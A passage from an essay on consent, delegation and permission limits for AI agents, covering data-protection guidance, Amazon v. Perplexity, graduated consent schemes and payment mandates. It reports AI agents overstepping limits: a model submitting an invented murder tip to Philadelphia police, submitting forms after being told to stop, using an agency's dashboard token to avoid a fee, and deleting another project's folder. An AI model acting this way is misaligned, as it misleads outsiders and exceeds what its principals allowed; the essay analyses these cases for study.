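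The companies and experts it consulted disagreed about how to do this. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can see for a given task, and perhaps allow more once it had proved reliable. Others wanted to give the agent wider access from the start, because an agent that knows more about a person can do more for her.

Explicit consent is one way to justify using especially sensitive data, such as health information, but the ICO thinks it may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the agent also works properly without that data. An agent can also come across sensitive facts that its task didn't seem to involve. If Ana asks her agent to plan a week of dinners, it might infer from her pharmacy receipts that she has diabetes. She would probably welcome a suitable menu, but she never explicitly agreed to the inference. If she objects, the company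 may struggle to find every place where the agent has stored or shared that information.

All this concerns what organisations do with personal information and doesn't settle what else an agent may do. Even if Meta had a legal basis for storing Robb's address, Robb could still object that Muse had no permission to invite a buyer there. The EDPB similarly distinguishes agreeing to take part in a study from agreeing to the use of one's data.

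In another chapter, *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, the ICO states that its report isn't guidance. The ICO listed separate guidance on agentic AI among its plans for 2026/27 in a response to the government. It also consulted in spring 2026 on draft guidance about automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) describes new regulations that require the Information Commissioner to write such a code as well.

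Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, has gone into more detail in its 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the regulator wants clear rules on what an agent may remember, why and for how long. If one agent does several jobs, it can end up using information stored for one job in another. The agent's memory is then like a biobank's collection of samples, because anyone who gives the agent a new task can draw on it.

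### How far the comparison holds

Broad consent is the best precedent for consenting to something nobody has planned yet, but it depends on a limited purpose and a standing reviewer, and most AI agents have neither.

An instruction such as "act for me online" is as vague as "scientific research", which the EDPB rejects. "Find me a flat to rent in Leeds" is more like "cancer research", because it lets the agent decide whether an unexpected act is part of the job. Robb's "Allow Always" specified a channel but no purpose, as if a biobank told donors that it would use their blood without saying that the use was research.

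The reviewer is harder to replace. An ethics committee reads a proposal before the study begins, and it should be independent of the researchers. Muse's security agent also checks actions before they happen, but Meta runs it. It compares each action with the user's settings, whereas a committee can ask whether donors would have expected the study at all. The ICO suggests that organisations may need a separate system to monitor their agents. Such a system could keep up with an agent that performs 300 acts a month, which no committee could. But ethics committees approve projects rather than each use of a sample, and an independent body could similarly review new kinds of act, such as accepting offers on a user's behalf, before a company released them. That body still wouldn't know about individual circumstances, such as the funeral that made Ana's routine invoice reminder so hurtful.

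In other ways, the comparison favours giving an AI agent's principal more control than a donor gets. Sheehan and colleagues' best argument against dynamic consent is that research serves future patients and depends on a stable group of donors. An agent looking for a flat for Ana works for her, so she is in the position of the customer in the sandwich shop. Asking her also takes much less effort than tracing half a million donors, although she might start answering out of habit if the agent asked too often. She also has more to lose from a single act. An agent could commit her to a lease, whereas a study of stored samples could expose a donor's private information or serve a cause the donor dislikes.

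The EDPB's two tests would still work well for an AI agent. If Ana's agent books a viewing, that is within the purpose she named, and she would expect it. Paying a landlord a €500 deposit to hold the flat overnight would serve the same purpose, but she might well not expect it, so the agent should ask her. At a hospital, the research team would apply these tests first, and an ethics committee could then correct the team's decision. Ana's agent would apply them to its own plans, usually with nobody to check the result. Ana can make her purpose clearer by writing a better instruction, but she can't appoint a committee to review how the agent applies the tests.

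## People affected who gave no consent

Alice couldn't excuse the break-in at the cloud company by approving of it, because the servers weren't hers. Any act of consent releases other people only from duties they owe to the person consenting. If Ana tells Ben to take her bicycle and her neighbour's, he may take only hers, however detailed her instructions or formal her permission.

An act can leave someone worse off without wronging them. If Ana's AI agent buys the last ticket for a concert, the next person in the queue is disappointed, but nobody owed them a ticket. If the agent gets the ticket by cancelling another customer's order, it wrongs that customer. Whether Ana needs someone's permission depends on what claims they have, not on how much they mind.

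Sometimes the other person has already permitted Ana to do something, and it is unclear whether she may send someone else to do it. A friend who lends her his cottage might not want Ben there, even to fetch her coat, and Ana's trust in Ben doesn't settle whether he may go.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a tip through their website about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had invented the tip, which described "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect.

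Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to the company's October report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal details and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Judging from the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

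So the model may have kept to its instructions, depending on whether a false murder tip counts as "destructive", but this makes no difference to the police. Even if Anthropic had expressly allowed the model to send invented tips and had named the site and the case, the tip would have been just as wrong, because Anthropic cannot release anyone from the duty not to mislead a murder inquiry. That duty is owed to the police, the victim's family and anyone who might have fitted the description.

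In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. This plainly went beyond what Anthropic had allowed, but whoever received the forms would have had the same complaint if Anthropic had allowed it. Narrower instructions can still protect outsiders, since "submit no forms" would have ruled out the tip. But they do so only when the principal thinks of the outsiders or wants the same limit for her own reasons.

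The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and similar incidents as minimal. The police replied that their safeguards didn't make it less serious for an AI system to present fabricated information as a person's knowledge of a homicide. Both statements can be true, because a wrong can be serious even when a spam filter stops it from doing much harm. Anthropic is changing its training and has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

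Another incident is harder to judge. Claude Mythos 5, working for an Anthropic researcher, noticed that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. It used one to query the agency's database without paying the usual fee, Search Engine Journal reports. The agency had permitted some use of the token, but presumably only for the dashboard, and the researcher couldn't waive the fee on the agency's behalf.

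### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon lets its customers log in, search its shop and place orders. Since 2025 it has been in court with the AI company Perplexity over whether customers may send an AI agent to do this for them.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep Perplexity's AI products out of Amazon's shop. Perplexity then chose not to use a "user-agent string", a short label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. The Indian Express reports that Perplexity said Amazon's real worry was that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

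Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out while the case continued. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), she did so because Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. On that view, a customer's permission isn't enough without Amazon's. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold during the appeal.

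Stockopedia reports that at the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested one way to see the case is that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much would depend on the proper analogy.

On 4 August the court lifted the injunction without adopting the key analogy. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They considered the Assistant, "however advanced", a tool, so either the customer or Perplexity had to be gaining access. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions, but only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers with the Assistant's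 help.

The judges were also reluctant to stretch a criminal statute. They thought Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an AI-assisted browser.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, the AI agent that had sold Robb's keyboard. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed", as quoted in Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data on its own servers contradicted.

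Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. On 1 December the judge cut parts of it but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

The August ruling leaves a lot undecided, because it concerned a temporary order and one particular design. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The National Law Review adds that different evidence might still show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough for Perplexity itself to have gained entry. The outcome could also differ for an AI agent that contacts a shop from its developer's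 servers. Muse may well be such an agent, because it keeps working after its user has closed the app.

The court also said that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. If Ana is the one who accesses Amazon when her agent shops there, she is also the most likely person to have broken those terms, as Amazon hinted in its message to Muse's users. Under Llewellyn's theory of unread terms, a ban on AI agents would bind her only if it was reasonable.

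The judges asked who had entered Amazon's computers, which is a different question from whose permission the entry needed. If the second question is simply about consent, Amazon has the better case. On Dougherty's account, a permission covers what the evidence supports, and Amazon had told Perplexity no. Anyone who thinks customers may send AI agents anyway must argue that Amazon isn't entitled to refuse.

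### Whether a platform may refuse

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make that argument in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They wrote in July, before the appeals court ruled, when it looked as though the law might require permission from both the user and the platform. They propose a delegation principle, under which someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an AI agent. Platforms could still refuse an agent, but there would be a strong presumption against refusal.

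Their main reason is that a delegate needs no entitlement of its own. A relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority, so ignoring the relative means ignoring the patient. They also compare an AI agent to a browser, since a website shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers. The agent must stay within what the user authorised and any limits that bind the user herself. The principle therefore wouldn't excuse the Philadelphia tip, which no human was entitled to send either.

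A platform might reply that it can already forbid customers to share an account with another person. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend who borrows Ana's account gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, while an AI agent gets nothing for itself. That is true of the software, but the company behind it may charge for the service or learn from what the agent sees. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent which also collects training data for its developer has gone beyond its user's authority. The company's fee alone seems a poor reason to let platforms ban agents, since companies profit from browsers too.

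The objection from ownership is harder to answer. Amazon's servers belong to Amazon, and American competition law doesn't generally require a business to help its rivals. Pattison and colleagues accept that this is the current law, but want legislators to change it. They point out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also come between a website and its visitor. The comparison works well for an agent that reads pages but is weaker for one that places orders, because a mistaken purchase may leave the shop with a return to process.

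Platforms also worry about cost. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. But programs that gather training data cause much more of the load. By one estimate, they produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. The proposal would let websites block those programs, and restrict users' agents when the costs are real. Pattison and colleagues are less sympathetic about lost advertising revenue, since people may already block advertisements, and they suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read.

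Large numbers of AI agents could also overwhelm places that people built for each other. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles, and Wikipedia banned it after volunteers noticed. Pattison and colleagues think the ban fits their principles. They would allow restrictions that address a concrete risk by the least restrictive means, provided the restrictions don't do more harm than good. They would accept grounds such as fraud, server load and other people's privacy, but not locking in customers or favouring the platform's own agent. They would also require platforms to disclose what they block, and agents to identify themselves.

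By these standards, neither side in the Amazon dispute does very well. Perplexity kept the Assistant from identifying itself. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which sounds more like a commercial disappointment than a concrete harm. Amazon's claim that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details would be a much better reason to object if true, but Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

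*Delegation Rights* proposes a more cautious arrangement, in which only certified AI agents would have protected access. Certified agents would have to meet standards for things such as security, records and how little data they collect, and a platform couldn't reject them merely for being automated. The proposal requires certification because the company running an agent doesn't bear all the harm from its mistakes, some of which falls on people who have never used it. In the proposal's economic model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform bargain over the gains, and everyone else is represented only as a cost.

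### Bystanders

Suppose Ana lets an AI agent read all her email, including messages from her friend Carla about Carla's divorce. Ana has waived her own claim to keep software out of her inbox, but Carla hasn't agreed to anything. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern effects on people like Carla, who have never dealt with the agent.

By writing to Ana, Carla permitted her to read the message, and probably expected some software to sort it, but she didn't permit Ana to repeat it to strangers. If Ana's agent inherits her limits, as Pattison and colleagues propose, it mustn't repeat the message either. But inherited limits give less protection against things that Ana could do only in theory. She could reread ten years of correspondence and work out which of her friends were short of money. Carla never had to worry about that when she decided what to tell Ana, but an agent could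 do it in minutes.

An agent should ask Carla when asking is easy, for example before it gives her phone number to a plumber. It can't sensibly ask everyone who appears in 4,000 messages. Those people would also hear from the agents of everybody else they know, and would soon agree out of habit. A request can itself do the damage, as it would if the agent asked Carla's employer whether it could mention her divorce. Since most bystanders don't know the agent exists, their silence can't count as tacit consent.

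People who gave no consent have to be protected by duties that hold whether or not anyone has consented, and by liability when someone breaches those duties. Suppose a check on outgoing messages would cost €2 per user per year and prevent €5 of expected harm, €1 to the user and €4 to other people. A user who cared only about her own losses would pay at most €1 for the check, so a company competing for such users would leave it out. If the company had to compensate the other people, it would have a reason to include the check, because leaving it out would cost €4 in expected compensation and including it would cost €2. Better consent from users wouldn't have the same effect, because they would only be agreeing to other people's losses.

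European law already provides part of this. Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can treat software, including AI systems, as a product subject to no-fault liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. It may still be hard to identify who should pay, since different companies may supply the model, the tools and the software that connects them, and it is even harder to decide how much compensation someone should receive for a breach of confidence.

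Liability also depends on someone finding out what happened. The false tip sat in the Philadelphia police's records for 72 days before Anthropic discovered it, and Anthropic took another nine days to tell them. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A police department can at least search its records once somebody warns it. If an agent accidentally revealed Carla's news to a stranger, she might never learn how he knew. Companies should therefore have a duty to tell the people affected, and messages written by software should carry a label saying that software wrote them.

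To tell Carla what happened, the company needs records of what the agent did, and those records may contain the email she wanted to keep private. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting who can open such records and setting different retention periods for routine data and evidence about incidents. The safety of Carla's email would then depend on a company she had never chosen.

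## Consent graduated by scope and time

Graduated consent divides a permission by kind of act, stakes and duration, so that an agent may do some things without asking, must ask before doing others, and may never do the rest. If Ana wants to sell a desk, she could let her AI agent answer buyers' questions until the end of January, make it ask her before it accepts an offer, and forbid it to give out her address. Dynamic consent offers biobank donors something similar. The American rule that a power of attorney must expressly authorise gifts also divides authority by kind of act.

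### The argument and its premises

The argument for graduated consent runs as follows:

1. A person can permit acts she has never thought of, as long as she understands the description that limits them.
2. Limits on things such as the kind of act and the amount give her a description she can understand.
3. Her circumstances change, and an expiry date makes her decide again instead of leaving an old permission in force.
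4. Questions use up her attention, so an agent should keep them for acts where a mistake would cost most.
5. So she should divide her permission by kind of act, stakes and duration.

Premise 1 follows if Manson is right that all consent is broad within limits. Premise 2 depends on how the permission is worded. Almost anyone can understand "spend up to €50", but most people can't tell from "write access to the calendar" whether the agent can cancel a meeting. Forty precise settings would be no better than a single on/off switch if Ana accepted them all without reading them.

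A shorter expiry period reduces how long a permission outlasts the reason for it, but requires more renewals. If the reason ends at a random moment, the permission stays in force for an average of half the renewal period afterwards, which is 45 days with a 90-day period and three and a half days with a seven-day one. But the seven-day period means about 52 renewals a year instead of four, and Ana may start approving them without thinking. She is more likely to consider each request if it shows her how the agent has used the permission and what has changed since she last approved it, such as the lease she has signed.

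How long a permission should last also depends on what happens if the person who gave it doesn't answer a request to renew it. If she went into hospital, her agent's permission to trade online should run out within days, but its permission to pay her rent shouldn't.

Premise 4 concerns how much harm a mistake could do, not how unusual an act is. Filing her receipts by colour is odd but harmless, so the agent needn't ask first. It may still need to ask before making a payment to a new account, even if the payment is quite ordinary.

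None of this makes a simple yes invalid, but it does give a principal and her software the limits that friends can leave unsaid.

### Seven ways to divide a permission

A principal can limit a permission along at least seven dimensions. The table applies them to Ana's desk.

| Dimension | A limit Ana might set | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of act | Answer questions, but ask before accepting an offer | Whether "I could do €80" is an acceptance |
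| Resource | Use the marketplace inbox and no other mail | What the agent does with facts it reads there |
| Amount | Take no less than €60 | Whether €60 is a good price |
| Counterparty | Deal only with buyers who have verified accounts | Whether a verified buyer is honest |
| Reversibility | Make only reservations that she can cancel | How a buyer will react if she cancels |
| Duration | Stop when the desk sells, or on 31 January | What happens to offers still open that day |
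| Onward delegation | Pass no part of the job to another agent | Whether the marketplace's own software counts |

If Robb had been able to add "ask before accepting an offer" to his "Allow Always", Muse would have had to consult him about the CA$10 before the buyer set out.

A limit on amount needs a total as well as a cap on each act. Whether an act can be reversed changes with time and depends on other people. Ana may be able to cancel an order today but not tomorrow, and if she calls off a sale after the buyer has crossed town, the buyer has still lost an evening.

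### One level for the whole agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a simpler scheme of five levels, each defined by the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator who directs the agent's work. At the second, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At the third, the user is a consultant, and the agent takes the lead but asks the user for advice and preferences. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only about risky steps or when it gets stuck. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can watch and press an emergency stop.

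Five levels are easier to remember than seven dimensions, and they describe what Ana has to do while the agent works, which a list of limits leaves out. She could go to bed if she were an observer, for example, but would have to stay within reach as a consultant.

However, a level doesn't specify which acts the agent may carry out. An agent with Ana as its approver is much less dangerous if it can only sort newsletters than if it can use her bank account. A single level is also too coarse for an agent that does several jobs. With graduated consent, Ana can choose a different role for each kind of act, such as observer for newsletters, approver for purchases and collaborator on a letter to her landlord's lawyer. She should be an observer only where she could undo a mistake or live with it, because an emergency stop can come too late, as it would have at PocketOS.

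### The delegation envelope

*Toward a Science of Intent*, a conceptual paper from April 2026, gives a formula for the set of acts an agent may carry out without asking. It calls this set the delegation envelope. An act *a* belongs to the envelope if

Pr( σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K ) ≥ α(R(a)).

The left-hand side is the probability that four conditions all hold, since ∧ means "and":

- σ(a): the act is what the principal asked for.
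- ε(a): the agent is relying on information it may use, such as a current price and not last month's.
- π(a): the agent is using a permitted method.
- ι(a): the agent has the authority to do it.

The agent estimates this probability given *h*, the history of the exchange so far, and *K*, the written terms of the job. On the right-hand side, R(a) measures how serious the act is, and α converts that seriousness into the lowest acceptable probability. As acts become more serious, this threshold rises or stays the same.

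The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and beyond it either abstains or passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it. In the paper's example, an employee needs a new flight because a supplier has moved a meeting. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. It can then hold a seat and draft a message to the traveller. It has to ask if the increase is close to $200, and it may not buy an international ticket without approval. If nobody gives that approval, it has to release any seat it is holding.

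Suppose Ana's agent judges that an act is 95% likely to meet all four conditions. The agent goes ahead if the act is a small refundable purchase, which has a threshold of 90%, but has to ask Ana first if the act is deleting business records, which has a threshold of 99%.

*Toward a Science of Intent* doesn't specify how to choose the thresholds, but the costs of a question and a mistake suggest a method. Say that interrupting Ana costs her €1 worth of time and always gets the right answer. If the agent is right with probability *p* and a mistake would cost *C*, acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The agent should act alone only if this is less than €1, so the threshold is

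1 − €1/C.

For a wrong purchase that would cost Ana €10 to sort out, the threshold for acting alone is 90% confidence. For lost records worth €100, it is 99%. At 95% confidence, acting alone has an expected cost of 50 cents in the first case and €5 in the second, so asking her is justified only in the second.

The test is stricter than it first appears because all four conditions must hold. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 81%, so the agent would have to ask even about the purchase. To reach 90% overall, it would need to be about 97.4% sure of each.

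The formula also assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate. If only 80% of the acts it rates at 95% are authorised, it will pass tests that it should fail. A developer can check for this by comparing past estimates with what users later confirmed. *Toward a Science of Intent* also proposes rewording an instruction without changing its meaning and checking whether the envelope stays the same. The envelope is unstable if the agent may delete receipts when Ana writes "tidy my inbox" but not when she writes "clean up my inbox".

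A threshold for single acts can't catch acts that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as deleting Ana's photographs from her laptop and then cancelling the backup. The proposal therefore adds a test for sequences of acts, covering their order, their combined risk and whether anyone can reverse them. For example, a company may let an employee draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted.

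No experiment has yet shown that agents with such an envelope make fewer mistakes. The method moves ambiguity into written terms where people can see it but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't remove it. The formula sets only the threshold between acting and not acting, so someone still has to decide how far beyond that threshold the agent should keep asking and where it should drop the idea.

### One approval turned into a rule

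One way for Ana to set up the envelope is to build its limits gradually out of her replies. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to things such as files, email and websites. Many programs that use the standard offer only "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for each tool. If a user chooses "Always Allow" when an agent asks to search one folder, the agent can then use the same tool to search the whole computer.

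ConLeash describes each act by where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the act does, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier approval covers a new act only if it covers all four of these features. If Ana has let the agent read ordinary files in her sales folder, it can read another ordinary file there without asking. It has to ask before deleting that file, because deleting is a different effect, and before reading a file in her home folder, because the information comes from a different place.

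When the agent has to ask, Ana can choose how far her answer extends. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent is answering a customer's inquiry and wants to search for prices. The user can allow a search of the current file or of the whole sales folder. If she chooses the folder, her reply becomes a rule, and the agent can search there later without asking again. The program can also merge two approvals for files in the same folder into one rule for the folder. If two rules overlap, the more specific one applies, and if the closest rules conflict, the program asks the user.

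Ana can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files outside the project folder to external recipients". ConLeash enforces them by tracking sensitive information from one step to the next. Suppose the agent finds a private file, compresses it into an archive and tries to email the archive. The user has already allowed the tool used in each step, but ConLeash has marked the file as sensitive and carries the mark over to the archive, so it blocks the email. If the agent runs a program whose effects ConLeash can't predict, ConLeash marks the output as sensitive too.

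Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. In these sessions, 291 of the agents' 1,435 tool uses went beyond what the developer had previously allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of them. "Always Allow" caught none, since it doesn't prompt the user again after the first approval. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a language model judges whether each act is safe, caught six. In one session, an agent that had been working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and Auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

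The numbers make the comparison look more one-sided than it is. Li and colleagues point out that Auto mode has a different purpose, which is to detect acts that are dangerous in themselves. They also identified the 291 cases using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. So the result is good evidence that ConLeash keeps to the boundaries it has recorded, but not that those boundaries matched what the developers intended.

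ConLeash needs a language model to work out the four features of each act, and the model sometimes labels similar acts differently. This step takes about 4.7 seconds, while checking the rules takes about 0.008 seconds. ConLeash also has a small set of concepts. It couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it couldn't tell internal email addresses from external ones, and it can't express "allow for today". It therefore divides consent by scope but not by time, although its rules persist and can outlast the reason for them.

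### Limits that other people can check

ConLeash runs on the user's side, so a shop or hospital that deals with the agent can't see what the user has allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed digital credential that would show these permissions. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons and apps that ask to read someone's calendar.

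Ana logs in to a service that vouches for her identity and registers her agent there. She then issues a delegation token, a signed file that names her and the agent, lists what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or an address where others can check whether she has revoked it. When the agent contacts a shop, the shop can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for Ana and that the order is within her limits. If she allowed purchases up to €100 until Friday, the shop can refuse an order for €150, or any order on Saturday, even if the agent has misunderstood her.

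The credential can also record an agent's limitations so that others know about them. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal and drafts a recommendation but can't watch a specialist's video assessment. If the credential recorded this limitation, the portal could prompt a person to review the video.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a report, from limits on resources, such as files and accounts. They think resource limits should come first, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly and they still hold if someone tricks the agent. But people usually think in tasks, so South and colleagues suggest that the user write a plain instruction, for example that the agent may use the folders for one project but no financial folders. A language model would translate the instruction into formal rules for the user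 to review before they took effect. The review protects the user only if she can read the rules, so the software should translate them back into ordinary language, with a few examples of acts they allow and forbid.

*Overlaying Governance* criticises credentials of this kind because their contents stay fixed after the user issues them. It proposes checking conditions at each act, such as whether the agent is inside the company's network or whether ten seconds have passed. It also requires authority to narrow each time one agent passes work to another. If Ana's agent may spend €200 by Friday, it could let a helper spend €50 by Thursday, but not €300 or until Sunday. Narrowing alone doesn't protect the total, because three helpers with €150 each would all be within Ana's limit but could spend €450 between them. The software therefore has to count their combined spending.

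### Payments of unknown size

Banks and shops have dealt with open-ended permissions for years, because people often agree to a payment before anyone knows the amount. A hotel guest, for example, gives her card details before she uses the minibar. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), known as PSD2, protects her in article 76. She can get a refund from her bank or card company for a payment the recipient initiated if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the payment exceeded what she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract with the bank and the circumstances.

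Suppose the guest expected a bill of about €300 and the hotel charged €900. If she meets both conditions, the bank refunds the whole €900, not just the €600 she didn't expect, although she presumably still owes the hotel for her stay. The bank can make her prove that the conditions hold. Its contract can also exclude the refund if she consented directly to the bank and, where applicable, received details of the payment at least four weeks before it was due.

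The refund applies to payments that the guest did authorise. She agreed to pay the hotel, but the directive doesn't treat her agreement as covering whatever sum the hotel chooses. Its test resembles the one agency law applies to representatives, except that it depends on what the payer could expect rather than on what the other side could believe.

PSD2's successor will be a regulation. The final compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps both conditions in article 62 and gives the payer eight weeks from the debit to claim. It also covers money that a bank blocks before the final amount is known, as hotels and car hire firms often require. The payer must have agreed to the exact sum blocked, and that sum must be proportionate to what she could reasonably expect to pay. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament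 has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

During the negotiations, legislators considered letting payers reclaim any merchant-initiated payment without giving a reason. EuroCommerce (2025) and other industry associations objected that this would undermine trust and legal certainty. Under the compromise text, payers can get an unconditional refund only for direct debits. This limit seems sensible, because a hotel guest who could always reclaim her bill would have little reason to dispute only unfair charges.

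British banks apply limits before a payment instead of afterwards. With a variable recurring payment, a customer gives one approval for a series of payments whose timing and amounts can vary. Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2024) sets out the standard. The customer's consent specifies the recipient, the maximum for one payment, the maximum for a period such as a month, and an expiry date. Her bank must reject any payment that falls outside those limits or comes after she has revoked her consent.

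Suppose Ana lets her energy company take up to £150 at a time and £250 a month until 31 March. A bill for £120 goes through, but a second bill for £140 in the same month doesn't, because the total would be £260. If the monthly limit follows calendar months and she signs up on 16 June, the bank reduces June's limit to £125, since half the month has gone.

Under the standard, a customer who has consented once can count as having given explicit consent to each later payment, provided that the recipient is fixed and the amount has clear limits. This rule is an example of Manson's open but bounded consent. People first used these payments to move money between their own accounts. The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch Open Banking payment scheme* (2026) reports that a scheme for paying businesses and other organisations began on 2 June 2026, starting with utilities, charities, government bodies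 and financial firms.

The bank's independence matters because the company that wants the money doesn't decide whether its own request falls within the limits. The time limit is weaker, since a customer may choose "ongoing" instead of an expiry date. She can still cancel whenever she likes, but nothing then forces her to reconsider.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same approach to AI agents that shop. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure login, argues that today's payment systems are designed on the assumption that a human is present at the checkout. AP2 uses signed records called mandates, one for what the user is buying and a linked one for the payment. Ana approves the final basket if she is present, and otherwise signs open mandates beforehand. According to the payments company Eco, open mandates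 can specify permitted shops and items, a budget, a range of dates and rules about repeat purchases. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the completed mandates with its own digital key.

These records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but they may not be enough to resolve all of it. Suppose Ana signs a mandate for "running shoes, up to €120", and the agent buys a pair two sizes too small. The mandate proves that she authorised a purchase of that kind and price, but not that she agreed to shoes she can't wear. Similarly, the log entry for "Allow Always" didn't prove that Robb had agreed to a visit.

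The older payment rules may also fit AI agents badly. The British standard treats one consent as explicit consent to every payment only if the recipient is fixed, but people use a shopping agent partly so it can choose the shop. Under PSD2, a refund depends on whether the authorisation specified the exact amount. Ana's open mandate doesn't specify the amount, but the completed mandate her agent signs does. If a court treated the agent's signature as the authorisation, she could lose the refund just because she wasn't there to see the price.

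### Who decides what needs a question

One objection in principle to graduated consent is that if Ana can't foresee what her agent will do, she seems no better able to decide in advance which acts it should ask about. South and colleagues concede that it is hard to work out when a request needs explicit approval. A system that gets this wrong either asks too often or lets something critical through.

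But Ana doesn't need to foresee an act to place it in a class. She can require the agent to ask her before any payment over €50 without knowing what it will try to buy. A default rule can cover everything she didn't think of. South and colleagues describe one that sends an act to a human for approval if the policy neither expressly allows nor expressly forbids it. This stops the regress, since nobody has to predict which acts the default will cover. Ana doesn't have to write every rule herself either. A company can offer sensible defaults, just as legislators chose which acts need express words in a power of attorney.

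The objection still has some force when sorting an act into a class takes judgment, because the software then does decide when to ask Ana. A simple program can tell whether a payment exceeds €50. But deciding whether a message is sensitive, or whether "I could do €80" accepts an offer, takes interpretation, and in practice the agent or another AI system will do the interpreting.

Even when an agent sorts an action correctly, it may go ahead anyway, as Alice's agent did with the break-in in the hypothetical case of the class at midnight. A developer can reduce both problems by tying the strictest limits to things that ordinary software can measure, such as the recipient, the amount, the date or the number of files deleted, and having a separate program enforce them. The agent's judgment then matters mainly within those limits, where mistakes should do less harm.

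### The act that no category catches

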